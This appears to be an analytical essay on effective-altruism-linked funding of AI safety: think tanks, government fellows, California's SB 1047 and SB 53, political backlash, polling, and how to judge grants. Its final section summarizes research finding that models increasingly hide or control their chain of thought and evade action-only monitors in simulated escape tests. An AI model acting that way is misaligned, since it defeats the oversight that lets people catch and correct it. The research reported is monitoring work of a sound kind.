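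Money from people without AI holdings would help with both problems, but it is harder to find than it sounds. Anyone with an ordinary pension or index fund owns some AI stock, though too little to influence their judgment much. Governments can fund research without depending on one company's share price, but they have political interests and may want their own country's companies to win. Some groups instead restrict whose money they accept. METR, which tests advanced models, has said it does not accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has used free model access and computing credits from them.

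Paying critics several years in advance may protect them best. A group that spends $5 million a year and receives $25 million in cash can keep working for five years even if the donor's shares collapse or the donor dislikes its findings. The donor gives up the chance to stop paying for poor work, so this suits organizations with a record that outsiders can judge. Advance funding becomes possible on a large scale only when Anthropic's employees can sell their shares, in the spring of 2027. Employees who want the company to face honest scrutiny could then sell some of their stock, commit the cash for several years and let someone who owns none of the stock choose the recipients.

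## Seeking influence on government, and the political reaction

A law can bind every AI company, including those that ignore safety researchers. EA-linked donors have therefore paid for policy research, for specialists to work in government offices and for campaigns on particular bills, and a few have spent money on elections. Under American law, a charity may publish research and brief officials, but may lobby for a bill only to a limited extent and may not support candidates. Donors who want to do more use political committees or separate organizations, often called action funds.

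### Think tanks

Open Philanthropy made its largest early investment in policy in 2019, when it committed $55 million to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. By October 2023, it had spent more than $330 million on AI risks, including technical research, and several newer AI policy groups had opened in Washington. *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) linked most of these groups to effective altruism.

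These groups differed in how much they disclosed about their funding. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy got its money from another nonprofit, Rethink Priorities, which had received $2.7 million from Open Philanthropy to study AI governance. Eric Gastfriend, who had co-founded an effective altruist student group at Harvard, said he was funding Americans for Responsible Innovation entirely by himself. The AI Policy Institute's founder said only that its first donors were anonymous people in technology and finance. By then the group had already met two dozen lawmakers, and news outlets were repeating its polls.

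The boldest claim of influence concerns RAND, a research institute that has advised the US government since the 1940s. Politico reported in December 2023 that Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $15 million that year for work on AI and biosecurity. According to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, RAND's president, Jason Matheny, said at an internal meeting that October that its analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action". Days later President Biden signed an order requiring companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

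Matheny was talking to his own staff, so he had a reason to stress their importance. Officials might also have consulted RAND without Open Philanthropy's money. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, but California's lawmakers later used the same computing threshold.

### Fellows in government offices

In January 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended $2,869,940 for a class of technology policy fellows. Its grant page lists 15 fellows and their host organizations. Ten went to think tanks and other nonprofits. The other five went to Senator Martin Heinrich's office, a Senate subcommittee, the Defense Department, the Department of Health and Human Services and the federal cybersecurity agency. The cost averaged about $191,000 per fellow, including training and grants to some of the hosts.

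The program then became an independent nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Its founder, Remco Zwetsloot, described how it works in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Fellows take about ten weeks of part-time training, talk to possible hosts until both sides agree on a match, and then work full time for a year or two. Most received a base salary of $105,000, far less than AI companies pay. Zwetsloot kept the pay low to attract people willing to live on a government salary afterward.

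Politico's reporting made the program famous in October 2023, and Lazzaro (2023) summarized the findings in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. More than a dozen fellows worked on AI policy in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators helping the majority leader plan AI legislation, each had a fellow working on AI or a related issue. So did Richard Blumenthal, whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Critics quoted by Politico feared that the fellows would draw Congress's attention to distant dangers and away from rules that would restrain companies now.

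Lazzaro called this influence covert, which is too strong. A 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay such salaries, and Open Philanthropy's website named the fellow in Heinrich's office. But few people read a foundation's grant pages, and a citizen who met a Senate aide would have had no easy way to know who paid the aide.

Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objected that fellows should not work on policies in which their funder has an interest. Zwetsloot replied that Horizon takes no policy positions, lets the fellows and their hosts decide what to work on, and refuses money from donors who want a specific policy outcome. Those rules can stop a donor from giving orders, but they have less effect on who joins, since a program that began with an AI safety funder will probably attract people who already share some of the funder's concerns.

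There is little evidence of results. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* reports that every fellow who finished the program stayed in policy or public service. That is a good record for a training program, but it measures careers rather than influence on policy. One fellow helped run the government's program of free COVID tests and masks, which had nothing to do with AI. The leaders of Blumenthal's committee proposed licenses for advanced AI while a fellow worked in his office, but nobody has shown that the fellow shaped the plan, and Congress did not pass it.

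### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California has the best-documented case of EA-linked groups helping to write AI legislation. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 with three sponsors, the state's term for outside groups that propose or champion a bill. They were the political arm of Dan Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety; Encode Justice, a youth group that began by campaigning against biased algorithms; and Economic Security Action California, which campaigns on incomes and corporate power.

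Open Philanthropy had given the Center for AI Safety more than $9 million by then. But the center's political arm is a separate organization, so those grants are not evidence of who paid for its lobbying.

AI companies also shaped the bill. Anthropic asked for changes in July, and in August Wiener accepted several, dropping a planned state agency and limiting the attorney general's power to sue before harm occurred. Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. The legislature passed the bill, but Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings.

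Newsom asked a group of experts for advice instead. In June 2025 they recommended more transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. Wiener rewrote a smaller bill, SB 53, around those ideas, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto.

| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Main companies covered | Developers of models costing over $100 million to train | Developers of very large models with revenue over $500 million |
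| Written safety plan | Required | Required, and the company must publish it |
| Duty to take reasonable care against catastrophe | Yes | No |
| Ability to shut the model down | Required | Not required |
| Yearly outside audit | Required from 2026 | Not required |
| Reporting serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Usually within 15 days |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes |

The requirement to publish a safety plan is the part of SB 53 most clearly linked to EA-funded research. In September 2023 a team at the Alignment Research Center, now the separate nonprofit METR, urged companies to commit in advance to the protections they would need before building more dangerous models. Anthropic had worked with the team and published the first such policy that month. Other large companies followed, and at a summit in Seoul the next year, 16 companies promised to write one. SB 53 therefore required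 what the biggest companies had mostly agreed to do already.

Safety groups also kept a law on AI catastrophes under discussion after the veto. The sponsors of SB 53 included Encode, Economic Security Action California and the Secure AI Project, which Nick Beckstead, the former head of the FTX Future Fund, co-founded. But SB 53 left out the measures that safety groups had fought hardest for in SB 1047, such as the duty of care and the audits. Wiener chose what to put in the new bill, the governor's experts made it easier for him to defend politically, and opposition from companies had helped limit what could pass.

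Connections to a funder prove little about influence, as the experts whose report informed SB 53 illustrate. One of their three leaders, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, ran the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, which had hosted two of Open Philanthropy's fellows in 2022, so the report could be linked indirectly to Moskovitz's fortune. But another leader, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had publicly opposed SB 1047, and she signed the same report.

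### Campaign money

The largest EA-linked effort to influence elections failed. In 2022 Bankman-Fried funded Protect Our Future, a super PAC (a committee that may spend unlimited sums on an election if it does not coordinate with the candidate). It spent more than $10 million supporting Carrick Flynn, an effective altruist who ran for Congress in Oregon on a platform of preventing pandemics. He lost the Democratic primary by about two to one.

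By late 2025 the AI industry had a much larger fund, a $100 million super PAC called Leading the Future. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman running for Congress who wrote the RAISE Act, a state bill that set safety standards for AI. Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* reported that the attack helped Bores at first, because he was far from being the front-runner and now had a powerful enemy to talk about. New York enacted a version of his bill in December 2025.

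In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. This was company money rather than a philanthropic grant, but opponents of regulation tend to count both as spending by the same network. Public First Action is a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors, but Anthropic announced the gift. Super PACs must name their donors, although a donor can stay hidden by giving through such a nonprofit.

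### "Americanism, not effective altruism"

The Trump administration was hostile to AI safety policy well before it attacked effective altruism. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, and suggested that companies asking for regulation might want to crush their competitors. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* discusses this alongside an accusation by David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering". Regulatory capture means that companies shape the rules to their own advantage. SB 53 is a poor example because its main requirements apply to the largest developers, not to the small firms that a captured law would burden.

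In November 2025 Sacks called the supposed network the "Doomer Industrial Complex". Fortune reported that he blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion plot by effective altruist billionaires and cited Nirit Weiss-Blatt's map of the groups and their donors.

Fortune (2026) reports that Emil Michael, an under secretary of defense, tried to renegotiate a deal with Anthropic worth roughly $200 million so that the military could use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, has accused effective altruism of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission.

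The attacks multiplied in mid-September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies called for slower development. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, and that Michael told Fox News the push for AI safety came from an ideology that was "pretty dystopian". It also reports that Trump told Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that "the whole thing is a hoax".

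A memo followed a week later. Curi and Caputo (2026), who obtained a copy, report in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* that a political adviser to Trump who does not work at the White House wrote it, and that it then circulated there. Several accounts nonetheless call it a White House memo. It accused the movement of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". It named Dario and Daniela Amodei among the people who built the movement's network. It also listed subjects likely to alarm conservatives, such as abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds, without tying them directly to Dario Amodei.

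The line about foreigners is hostile but has a factual basis, since effective altruists do value a child in Malawi as much as a child in Michigan. Some also fund work on shrimp welfare. But the movement's main grantmaker has made its largest commitments to programs that keep children in poor families alive, so "shrimp over families" misrepresents its priorities.

A Democratic donor who has invested in an AI company also criticized the movement, telling Curi and Caputo that its beliefs are "crazy" and dangerous. In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) mocks the administration but also argues that rich technologists embraced the philosophy because it justified hoarding wealth.

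### The movement's answer

The most direct reply came from Peter Singer. In *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it* (2026), he points to the $1.4 billion that donors have given through GiveWell to charities expected to save over 340,000 lives. He adds that most people who know the movement's principles approve of it. The first point answers the memo's caricature well, but not Sacks's complaint, which was about money for AI policy. The second is weak evidence of wide popularity, since people who choose to learn about a philosophy are more likely than others to be sympathetic to it.

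Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism was more conciliatory. He told AFP, in the report eNCA carried, that effective altruism's ideas are "just strange enough" for people to sincerely misinterpret them, and that the movement could explain them better. He saw the attention as an opportunity and pointed to attendance at an October conference in New York.

Others had already tried to win over conservatives. In May 2026 a group called Humans First published a letter in which more than 60 Trump loyalists, including Steve Bannon, asked the president to examine and approve the most powerful models before their release. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reported that effective altruists had played a part in the group's origins, which led some Trump allies to suspect "astroturf", a campaign by wealthy interests that poses as a grassroots one. Sacks attacked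 the group as a front for effective altruism.

Trump later signed a pared-back order on AI oversight. Raw Story's *Trump's tech allies are losing a fight they didn't see coming* reports that Humans First claimed this as a win, but the group has an interest in taking credit, and the signers of its letter were prominent enough to lobby Trump without the group's help. Bannon and his allies presumably meant what they signed, though readers of the letter still had good reason to want to know who had helped start the group.

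### What the polls measure

Forlini writes that anti-AI sentiment "seems to have grown" since the administration's campaign began, and cites a Politico poll in which 63 percent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), the pollsters questioned 2,064 adults online on September 13–15. Seventeen percent called this outcome almost certain, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent saw a moderate one. Sixty percent of Trump voters and 70 percent of Kamala Harris voters saw at least a moderate risk.

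The poll cannot show that the campaign changed anyone's mind. It was conducted during the first days of the attacks, and it includes no earlier results for the same question. Many other events at about that time could also have affected opinion, including the company leaders' warnings that had provoked the attacks and news of AI agents breaking into outside companies' systems. Even with an identical poll from August, a change of less than about 3 points could have been chance, because the errors of the two polls would combine.

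Public opinion of AI had also begun to sour earlier. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes had cooled after two years of improvement. Nearly four in ten adults thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31 percent a year before, according to Semafor's report on the same survey. Later in September, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 percent of respondents were concerned about a threat to human survival. That figure is higher than Politico's, but the two polls do not show a rise, because being concerned about a threat is not the same as rating it a moderate risk.

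The surveys also count against Sacks's theory that donors manufactured the public's distrust. In the Gallup survey, nearly eight in ten adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and only 27 percent trusted businesses to use it responsibly. Neither worry is the main concern of EA-funded groups. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that majorities across the political spectrum said the government had done too little about AI.

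The fear that those groups have done most to spread is that AI will cause human extinction. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27 percent of voters in early June thought this was likely, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their top two issues. Years of funded advocacy may have helped to spread that belief, but if the aim was to make the danger a priority for voters, it had not succeeded by the summer.

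### Was there hidden coordination?

The charge combines several claims that need different evidence. One is that many of the groups share a funder, which the funder's own records confirm. Weiss-Blatt traced much of the money to a small circle of donors, which would have been very difficult if they had hidden it well.

Another claim, that some of the money is secret, is partly true. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a page compiled from tax filings, lists about $30.1 million in grants to Horizon between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures gave $11.8 million of this under its own name. But nearly 60 percent came through charities that sponsor donor-advised funds, which are accounts whose holders recommend grants for the charity to pay. The filings name the charity but not the person who recommended the grant.

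| Listed source of Horizon's money, 2022–2024 | Amount | Does the filing identify the donor? |
|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy Action Fund | $11.9 million | Yes |
| Silicon Valley Community Foundation | $6.5 million | No |
| National Philanthropic Trust | $7.5 million | No |
| Vanguard Charitable | $3.4 million | No |
| All others | $0.8 million | In most cases |

Open Philanthropy has paid many of its grants through a fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. If it also provided that $6.5 million, its share of Horizon's money rises from about 40 percent to about 61 percent. Readers can sometimes settle such questions by checking Open Philanthropy's public grants database, but the database omits some grants, and other donors publish nothing.

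The most serious claim is that the groups secretly coordinate or follow a donor's instructions. One person told Matsakis that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy had been coordinating with the Center for a New American Security, an established think tank that Open Philanthropy also funded. Neither group replied to her. Groups that want the same law routinely divide up the work, and the sponsors of SB 1047 did so in public. No one has produced an instruction from Open Philanthropy telling a fellow or a think tank what to recommend. But a funder seldom needs to give such instructions, because it can choose people who already agree with it and renew the grants it likes.

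### Compared with company lobbying

According to Lazzaro, Apple, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta together spent almost $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, about 24 times what Open Philanthropy recommended for that year's fellows. This comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because the companies' figure covers all their lobbying, including on taxes and antitrust law. Leading the Future's $100 million is a closer comparison for AI policy spending, and it is more than three times what Horizon received in three years.

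Companies use the same quiet methods. In December 2023 Politico reported that Google, Microsoft and other AI companies were helping to pay for AI fellows in Senate offices through the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which has placed scientists in Congress since 1973. Stretton's objection applies at least as strongly to those fellows, since their funders sell the products that Congress was considering regulating.

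One advantage of registered lobbying over philanthropy is disclosure. A lobbyist must report the client, the fee and the subject every quarter, and a senator who meets one knows whose interest the lobbyist represents. A fellow or a think tank scholar arrives as an independent expert, and many are, but the senator has to find out who pays them. Congressional offices could list each fellow's salary source on their websites, and think tanks could name every large donor in the reports they send to lawmakers. EA-linked funders could make both a condition of their grants without waiting for the companies to do the same.

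## Judging whether the funding did good

AI safety funders are trying to prevent a disaster that might never happen even without their funding. Because they have only one world to observe, they can't compare outcomes with and without the funding, the way a malaria researcher can compare deaths in villages with and without bednets.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the chance of an AI catastrophe in some period is 10 percent if the funding achieves nothing and 8 percent if it works. Someone who starts out thinking the funding is 50 percent likely to work, and then sees the period pass safely, should raise that estimate only to 50.5 percent. If the catastrophe happens, they should lower it to 44 percent. Neither outcome would be strong evidence about whether the funding worked, so anyone judging the funder has to look for evidence that arrives earlier.

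### People, papers and adopted methods

The easiest evidence to collect is a count of researchers trained or papers published, but this shows that the funding did good only if the work was useful. In the LessWrong thread *Dan Braun's Shortform*, Braun (2026) thanked researchers who had taken on ambitious safety projects that failed. A commenter called Buck replied that mechanistic interpretability had probably been "pretty bad" for the field, because its researchers could have done something better. If he is right, the interpretability papers that a funder lists as achievements also kept researchers from more useful work.

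Use of the work by people outside the field is better evidence. Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, reports that Open Philanthropy's technical team spent roughly $25 million on better tests of what AI agents can do. The American and British governments, OpenAI and Anthropic were already using some of them to measure whether AI could help with cyberattacks or with creating pandemics. These users could have chosen other tests. But a company can run a test, dislike the result and release the model anyway, so a funder also needs to know whether the results changed any decision.

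All these measures leave out what would have happened without the money. Open Philanthropy acknowledged early on that its grants relied on subjective judgments, including about what would happen if it did not make them (Muehlhauser 2016, *Efforts to Improve the Accuracy of Our Judgments and Forecasts*). Once it makes a grant, nobody can directly check its judgment about what would have happened otherwise.

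A funder can estimate roughly how much its grants helped by comparing the projects it barely funded with those it nearly funded. Suppose it tracks 40 projects just above its cutoff and 40 just below, and after two years 24 of the funded projects and 14 of the rejected ones have achieved their main aim. The grants seem to have raised the success rate by 25 percentage points, from 35 to 60 percent. With so few projects, the margin of error is about 21 points, and if some rejected applicants found money elsewhere, the comparison understates the effect of funding. The method also doesn't work for organizations that the funder helped to create, because there are no similar rejected applicants to compare them with.

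### Open Philanthropy's forecasting record

Recording a forecast before the result is known at least stops a funder from changing its stated expectations afterward. Open Philanthropy's investigators could attach predictions to a proposed grant, each with a probability and a date. By March 2022 they had made 2,850 predictions, according to Prieto. Of these, 1,345 had come due, and staff had scored 743 as true or false.

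Prieto measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. An 80 percent forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Open Philanthropy's average was 0.217, compared with 0.25 for someone who always answers 50 percent.

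This is a modest result. A forecaster would get the same score by sorting events into two groups, one in which 68 percent happen and one in which 32 percent do, and using each group's rate as the forecast for its events. Untrained volunteers in the first year of the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, scored about 0.21, though on different questions.

The staff were fairly well calibrated, meaning that events they called 60 percent likely happened about 60 percent of the time. They were worse at telling likely events from unlikely ones, which Prieto suggests was because they made most forecasts in seconds or minutes. They were also overconfident when nearly certain. They rated eight events more than 90 percent likely, and only five happened. That is a small sample, but if each event had really been 90 percent likely, the chance of three or more not happening would have been only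 about 4 percent.

The scores may overstate the organization's accuracy, because investigators who score their own forecasts can unintentionally read ambiguous results generously. Staff also hadn't marked 602 of the forecasts that were due as true or false. If those turned out no better than coin flips, the overall score would be about 0.232. GiveWell had a similar backlog when it reviewed its own record, with results for 198 of the 660 grant forecasts it made between 2021 and 2023. It concluded that it still had a lot of work to do before forecasting was really useful.

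For AI safety, the larger problem is that a funder could accurately predict the kinds of outcomes Prieto describes while paying for research that made nobody safer. His examples include whether a grantee would hire staff, whether Open Philanthropy would want to renew a grant, and whether an expert it trusted would think the work "very good". He also combines all of Open Philanthropy's causes, and although a quarter of the focus areas he compared did no better than chance, he doesn't name them.

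Only 13 percent of the forecasts looked four or more years ahead. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for old forecasts of ten years or more and found that they were hard to learn from. Many were too vague to score, and for others it was hard to find out what had happened.

Open Philanthropy's best-known long forecast has the same defect. In 2016 Karnofsky gave transformative AI at least a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2036, which Berger now calls "very prescient". If such AI does arrive by then, a forecast of exactly 10 percent would get a Brier score of 0.81, much worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50 percent (lower is better). "At least 10 percent" can't be scored because it isn't a single probability. Karnofsky deserves credit more for acting on a possibility that most donors ignored than for the accuracy of his forecast.

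Outsiders could make these exercises more convincing by forecasting the same outcomes and scoring the forecasts without knowing who made them. AI systems could do some of this work. One of Chen's commenters calls them superhuman at forecasting, but they would only need to match an investigator who spends a minute on each question to give funders a cheap second opinion.

### Doubting the framework

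Rao's September 2026 essay argues that effective altruists and their allies are good at expressing uncertainty in numbers but bad at doubting the system that produces the numbers, so better scores would not resolve Rao's objection. In Rao's view, they will debate whether a probability is 60 or 80 percent but are much less willing to ask whether they have chosen the right things to value, or why they should be the ones to set priorities. Rao thinks that another moral tradition or a practical skill may reveal something their framework cannot represent, and that they respond to such cases with more analysis when they should accept that the analysis has limits.

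The forecasting record fits his description. Open Philanthropy checked whether its investigators' forecasts about their grants were right, but those forecasts couldn't show whether preventing catastrophe was the right aim.

Coefficient Giving's leaders had answered part of this criticism before Rao made it. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen write that they deliberately fund people who disagree with them and with each other. For example, they supported one group that found language models could help people with little laboratory training develop pathogens, and another that found the models of the time did not substantially increase the risk of a biological attack. They also held an essay contest on AI risk and gave the top prize to a paper that "strongly challenged" their thinking.

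This is good evidence that the funder tolerates dissent about facts. It is a weaker answer to Rao, because the prize went to the Forecasting Research Institute, which specializes in assigning probabilities. Worldview diversification is a better reply, because the funder sets money aside in case its values are wrong, although the same few people still choose which worldviews count as plausible.

Rao's argument also leaves a practical difficulty, because donors who refuse to calculate must still choose between causes. A donor who gives $1 million to one cause can't give it to the others, whether or not anyone believes the causes can be compared. Refusing to calculate may, however, make the donor more willing to let other people share in the choice.

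### Reviews by outsiders

People outside the funder can ask questions that its staff would not. From 2016 to 2021, a writer using the name Larks published a yearly review of AI safety organizations on the EA Forum, reading their papers and comparing their output with their budgets. In 2023, a group of anonymous researchers began posting critiques of individual laboratories on the same forum. They argued that Redwood Research had too few senior machine learning researchers and had produced too little for its money.

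The Redwood critique shows why such reviews are useful and how they can mislead. Redwood's largest funder had close ties to its leaders, so an independent opinion was valuable. But Redwood later became a leading group in AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they have bad aims. In 2026, OpenAI brought it in to investigate the Hugging Face breach. A donor who had relied on the 2023 assessment would probably have stopped funding Redwood too soon. The critics may still have been right about the early work and may have helped Redwood improve.

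Reviewers on the forum usually see only what an organization publishes, so they can miss private advice to a company or a failed project that nobody wrote up. Many also belong to the same movement and may apply for grants themselves, which gives them a reason to stay anonymous and may lead readers to question their motives. A funder could pay specialists from other fields to review some of its grants and promise in advance to publish the findings. The grants would need to be chosen at random, because a funder that picks them itself will be tempted to pick its successes.

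### Who started the field, and who was slow

In its March 2026 letter, Coefficient Giving lists AI safety among its biggest achievements, writing that from 2015 it "jumpstarted" the field and supported groups that later did field-defining work in alignment, control and governance.

The word is too strong for the field as a whole. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute had been working on AI safety for years, and Elon Musk promised his $10 million before Open Philanthropy made its first grant. Russell's main idea also predated the grant that funded the launch of his center.

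The claim is more convincing for control and governance than for alignment. Redwood, whose main supporter was Open Philanthropy, did much to establish control as a subject. In governance, EA-funded researchers helped develop the safety policies that the big AI companies later adopted. In alignment, companies paid for more of the central work. Google employed DeepMind's safety researchers, and OpenAI and Anthropic built large teams.

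Open Philanthropy probably made the most difference by funding training, including its early support for MATS, because few companies would have trained people who might then work for competitors. A fairer claim is that Open Philanthropy was an early funder of AI safety, became the largest philanthropic one, and brought people into the field sooner than they would otherwise have come.

Open Philanthropy was also slow to respond when the field began to change. Berger admitted in March 2025 that its pace in 2024, when it committed roughly $50 million to technical safety research, had been "too slow" and that it was now trying to catch up. He gave two main reasons. Open Philanthropy had struggled to hire senior people, and its search for an outsider to run the program had failed. Its leaders had also been disappointed by the returns on their earlier technical grants, and did not realize quickly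 enough that better AI models were making such research more productive.

Peter Favaloro, who took over the program in late 2024, agreed that a shortage of grantmakers had held it back. He added that when his team looked for opportunities it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to fund, a shortage that more money alone would not have fixed.

Berger deserves credit for publicly admitting to spending too little, but grantmakers find that easier to admit than spending badly. His disappointment with earlier grants is more informative, but he does not say which grants disappointed him or why. Other donors could learn a great deal from those details. He also wonders whether safety advocates overstepped in ways that contributed to the political backlash against AI regulation. If so, some of the policy spending may have done harm.

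### Did safety research speed up AI?

The most serious charge of harm is that safety researchers helped make AI more capable and easier to sell. The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers.

A team from OpenAI and DeepMind, including Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, published an influential version of the method in June 2017. Christiano joined OpenAI after finishing his doctorate that year and eventually ran its language model alignment team (Filan 2021). He wanted to train AI systems on goals that nobody knows how to write down.

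Google paid for DeepMind's share of the work. OpenAI still relied on donations, including a $30 million grant from Open Philanthropy. The grant was for general support, so nobody can trace its dollars to this research, but it helped pay for the laboratory. OpenAI used the method to train ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022.

Christiano defended his work a few months later in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. In the comments, he argued at length with a critic who thought human feedback was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, an earlier model that had attracted far less attention. The critic estimated that ChatGPT's success was equivalent to an extra $10 billion of investment in making AI more capable. Christiano replied that the underlying models had improved and that simply training them on good examples of dialogue would have worked almost as well. He argued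 that the public had underestimated what language models could do and would have found out soon anyway.

| | Christiano | His critic |
|---|---|---|
| Main cause of ChatGPT's success | Better models than the public realized | Human feedback |
| Without the safety researchers | Others would have used the method or something as good | Others might have taken much longer |
| Time by which ChatGPT brought forward very powerful AI | 1–4 weeks | 8–16 weeks |

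Their disagreement narrowed once they compared numbers. The critic counted all spending on AI in 2023, which he put at $200 billion to $500 billion, and Christiano accepted that ChatGPT might have added $10 billion to that, or 2 to 5 percent. The critic's estimate of the delay was higher partly because he thought this money would go more directly into building very powerful AI. He credited human feedback with at least half of ChatGPT's effect, so by his figures the method accounts for at least four to eight weeks.

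They also disagreed about whether other people would have done the same work. Christiano argued that John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, wanted to make useful products and would have arrived at something similar. The critic answered that Schulman cared about safety too, so he was a poor example of what people without that concern would have done. The only other laboratory the critic knew of with its own version was Anthropic, where many of the same people had gone.

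Microsoft's Bing chatbot provided a rough test in early 2023 of whether a chatbot could be a viable product without human feedback. It was hostile to some users, and the critic took this as proof that it could not. But he relied on another commenter's guess about how Microsoft had trained it. Christiano considered the differences real but modest in comparisons of two OpenAI models, one trained with the full method and one with a simpler use of human ratings, though other changes between the models could also have affected the results.

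Another commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* argued that the safety researchers achieved nothing if others would have developed the method anyway, and did harm by speeding up AI if others would not have. Christiano rejected both claims, arguing that doing something earlier or differently can matter even if somebody would have done it eventually, and that a harm has to be weighed against the benefits before judging the whole effort bad.

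The first half of his answer applies to the harm as well as the benefit. If an earlier safety method is valuable, an earlier commercial boom can be harmful. A delay of 12 weeks, the middle of the critic's range, would have given the field's roughly 1,100 workers about 250 more person-years to prepare. But engineers gained a practical way to make models more helpful and less abusive, and ChatGPT alerted the public and governments to a technology few people had taken seriously. One commenter thought such surprises might increase support for regulation.

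It is therefore fair to hold safety researchers and the donors who supported OpenAI partly responsible for making AI more commercially useful, but the evidence does not show that the research did more harm than good. Christiano saw a stronger case against safety-minded people helping to train language models at all. That criticism applies directly to Open Philanthropy's grant, which helped OpenAI grow regardless of what happened to this one method.

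Funders can ask whether each proposal would help defenders more than anyone else. For example, one project that Thinking Machines Lab suggests for its grant program would test whether training can make a model better at finding and repairing security flaws while adding as little as possible to its ability to attack.

### More money, but weaker oversight

AI safety's funding and workforce have grown quickly, but one important part of the problem has been getting worse. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models before companies release them. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving AI agent were weakening, some faster than the researchers had anticipated.

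A common safeguard is to have one AI system monitor another, reading both its actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and are better at controlling what that reasoning reveals when asked to. When testers told models to escape from weak simulated enclosures, recent models were more likely than older ones to get past a monitor that could see only their actions. No other method can yet fully replace reading a model's reasoning.

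AISI had warned of this in May. Its *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 expert interviews to describe how oversight might deteriorate, and the researchers then tracked the warning signs in their tests. Most grantmakers have not checked their predictions as well.

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Jakub Pachocki and his colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found the same tendency. Models that are better at predicting text can do more reasoning without writing it down. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can make a model better at controlling the reasoning it does write down. The team calls its two measures imperfect but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor by reading their reasoning.

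Even if AI has become more dangerous, donors did not necessarily waste their money. Suppose that more powerful models would make a danger 50 percent worse each year, and that safety research removes a fifth of the result. The danger would still grow by 20 percent a year (1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2), even though the research was doing a great deal of good. Outsiders would see the same growth if more powerful models made the danger 20 percent worse and the research achieved nothing, so the trend alone cannot distinguish the two cases. The largest increase in grants came only in 2025, and some of the research it funded is unfinished.

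The warnings also don't prove that the funding worked. Better measurement is valuable because people can respond to a problem they know about, but a government paid for AISI's research and a company paid for OpenAI's. Some of the researchers may have trained in programs that EA donors supported, which would give those donors a small part of the credit.

OpenAI's findings suggest looking for a real effect in how companies train their models. Companies make those decisions, so a grant for research on oversight can reduce the danger only if they change what they do. Before making such a grant, a funder could record its estimate of the probability that, if it makes the grant, at least two leading companies will reject or alter a training method within two years because it makes their models harder to monitor. It could also ask outsiders to forecast the same thing assuming it makes no grant. The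 companies' decisions would still have many causes, but the funder would have made a prediction about an important result that other people could check.
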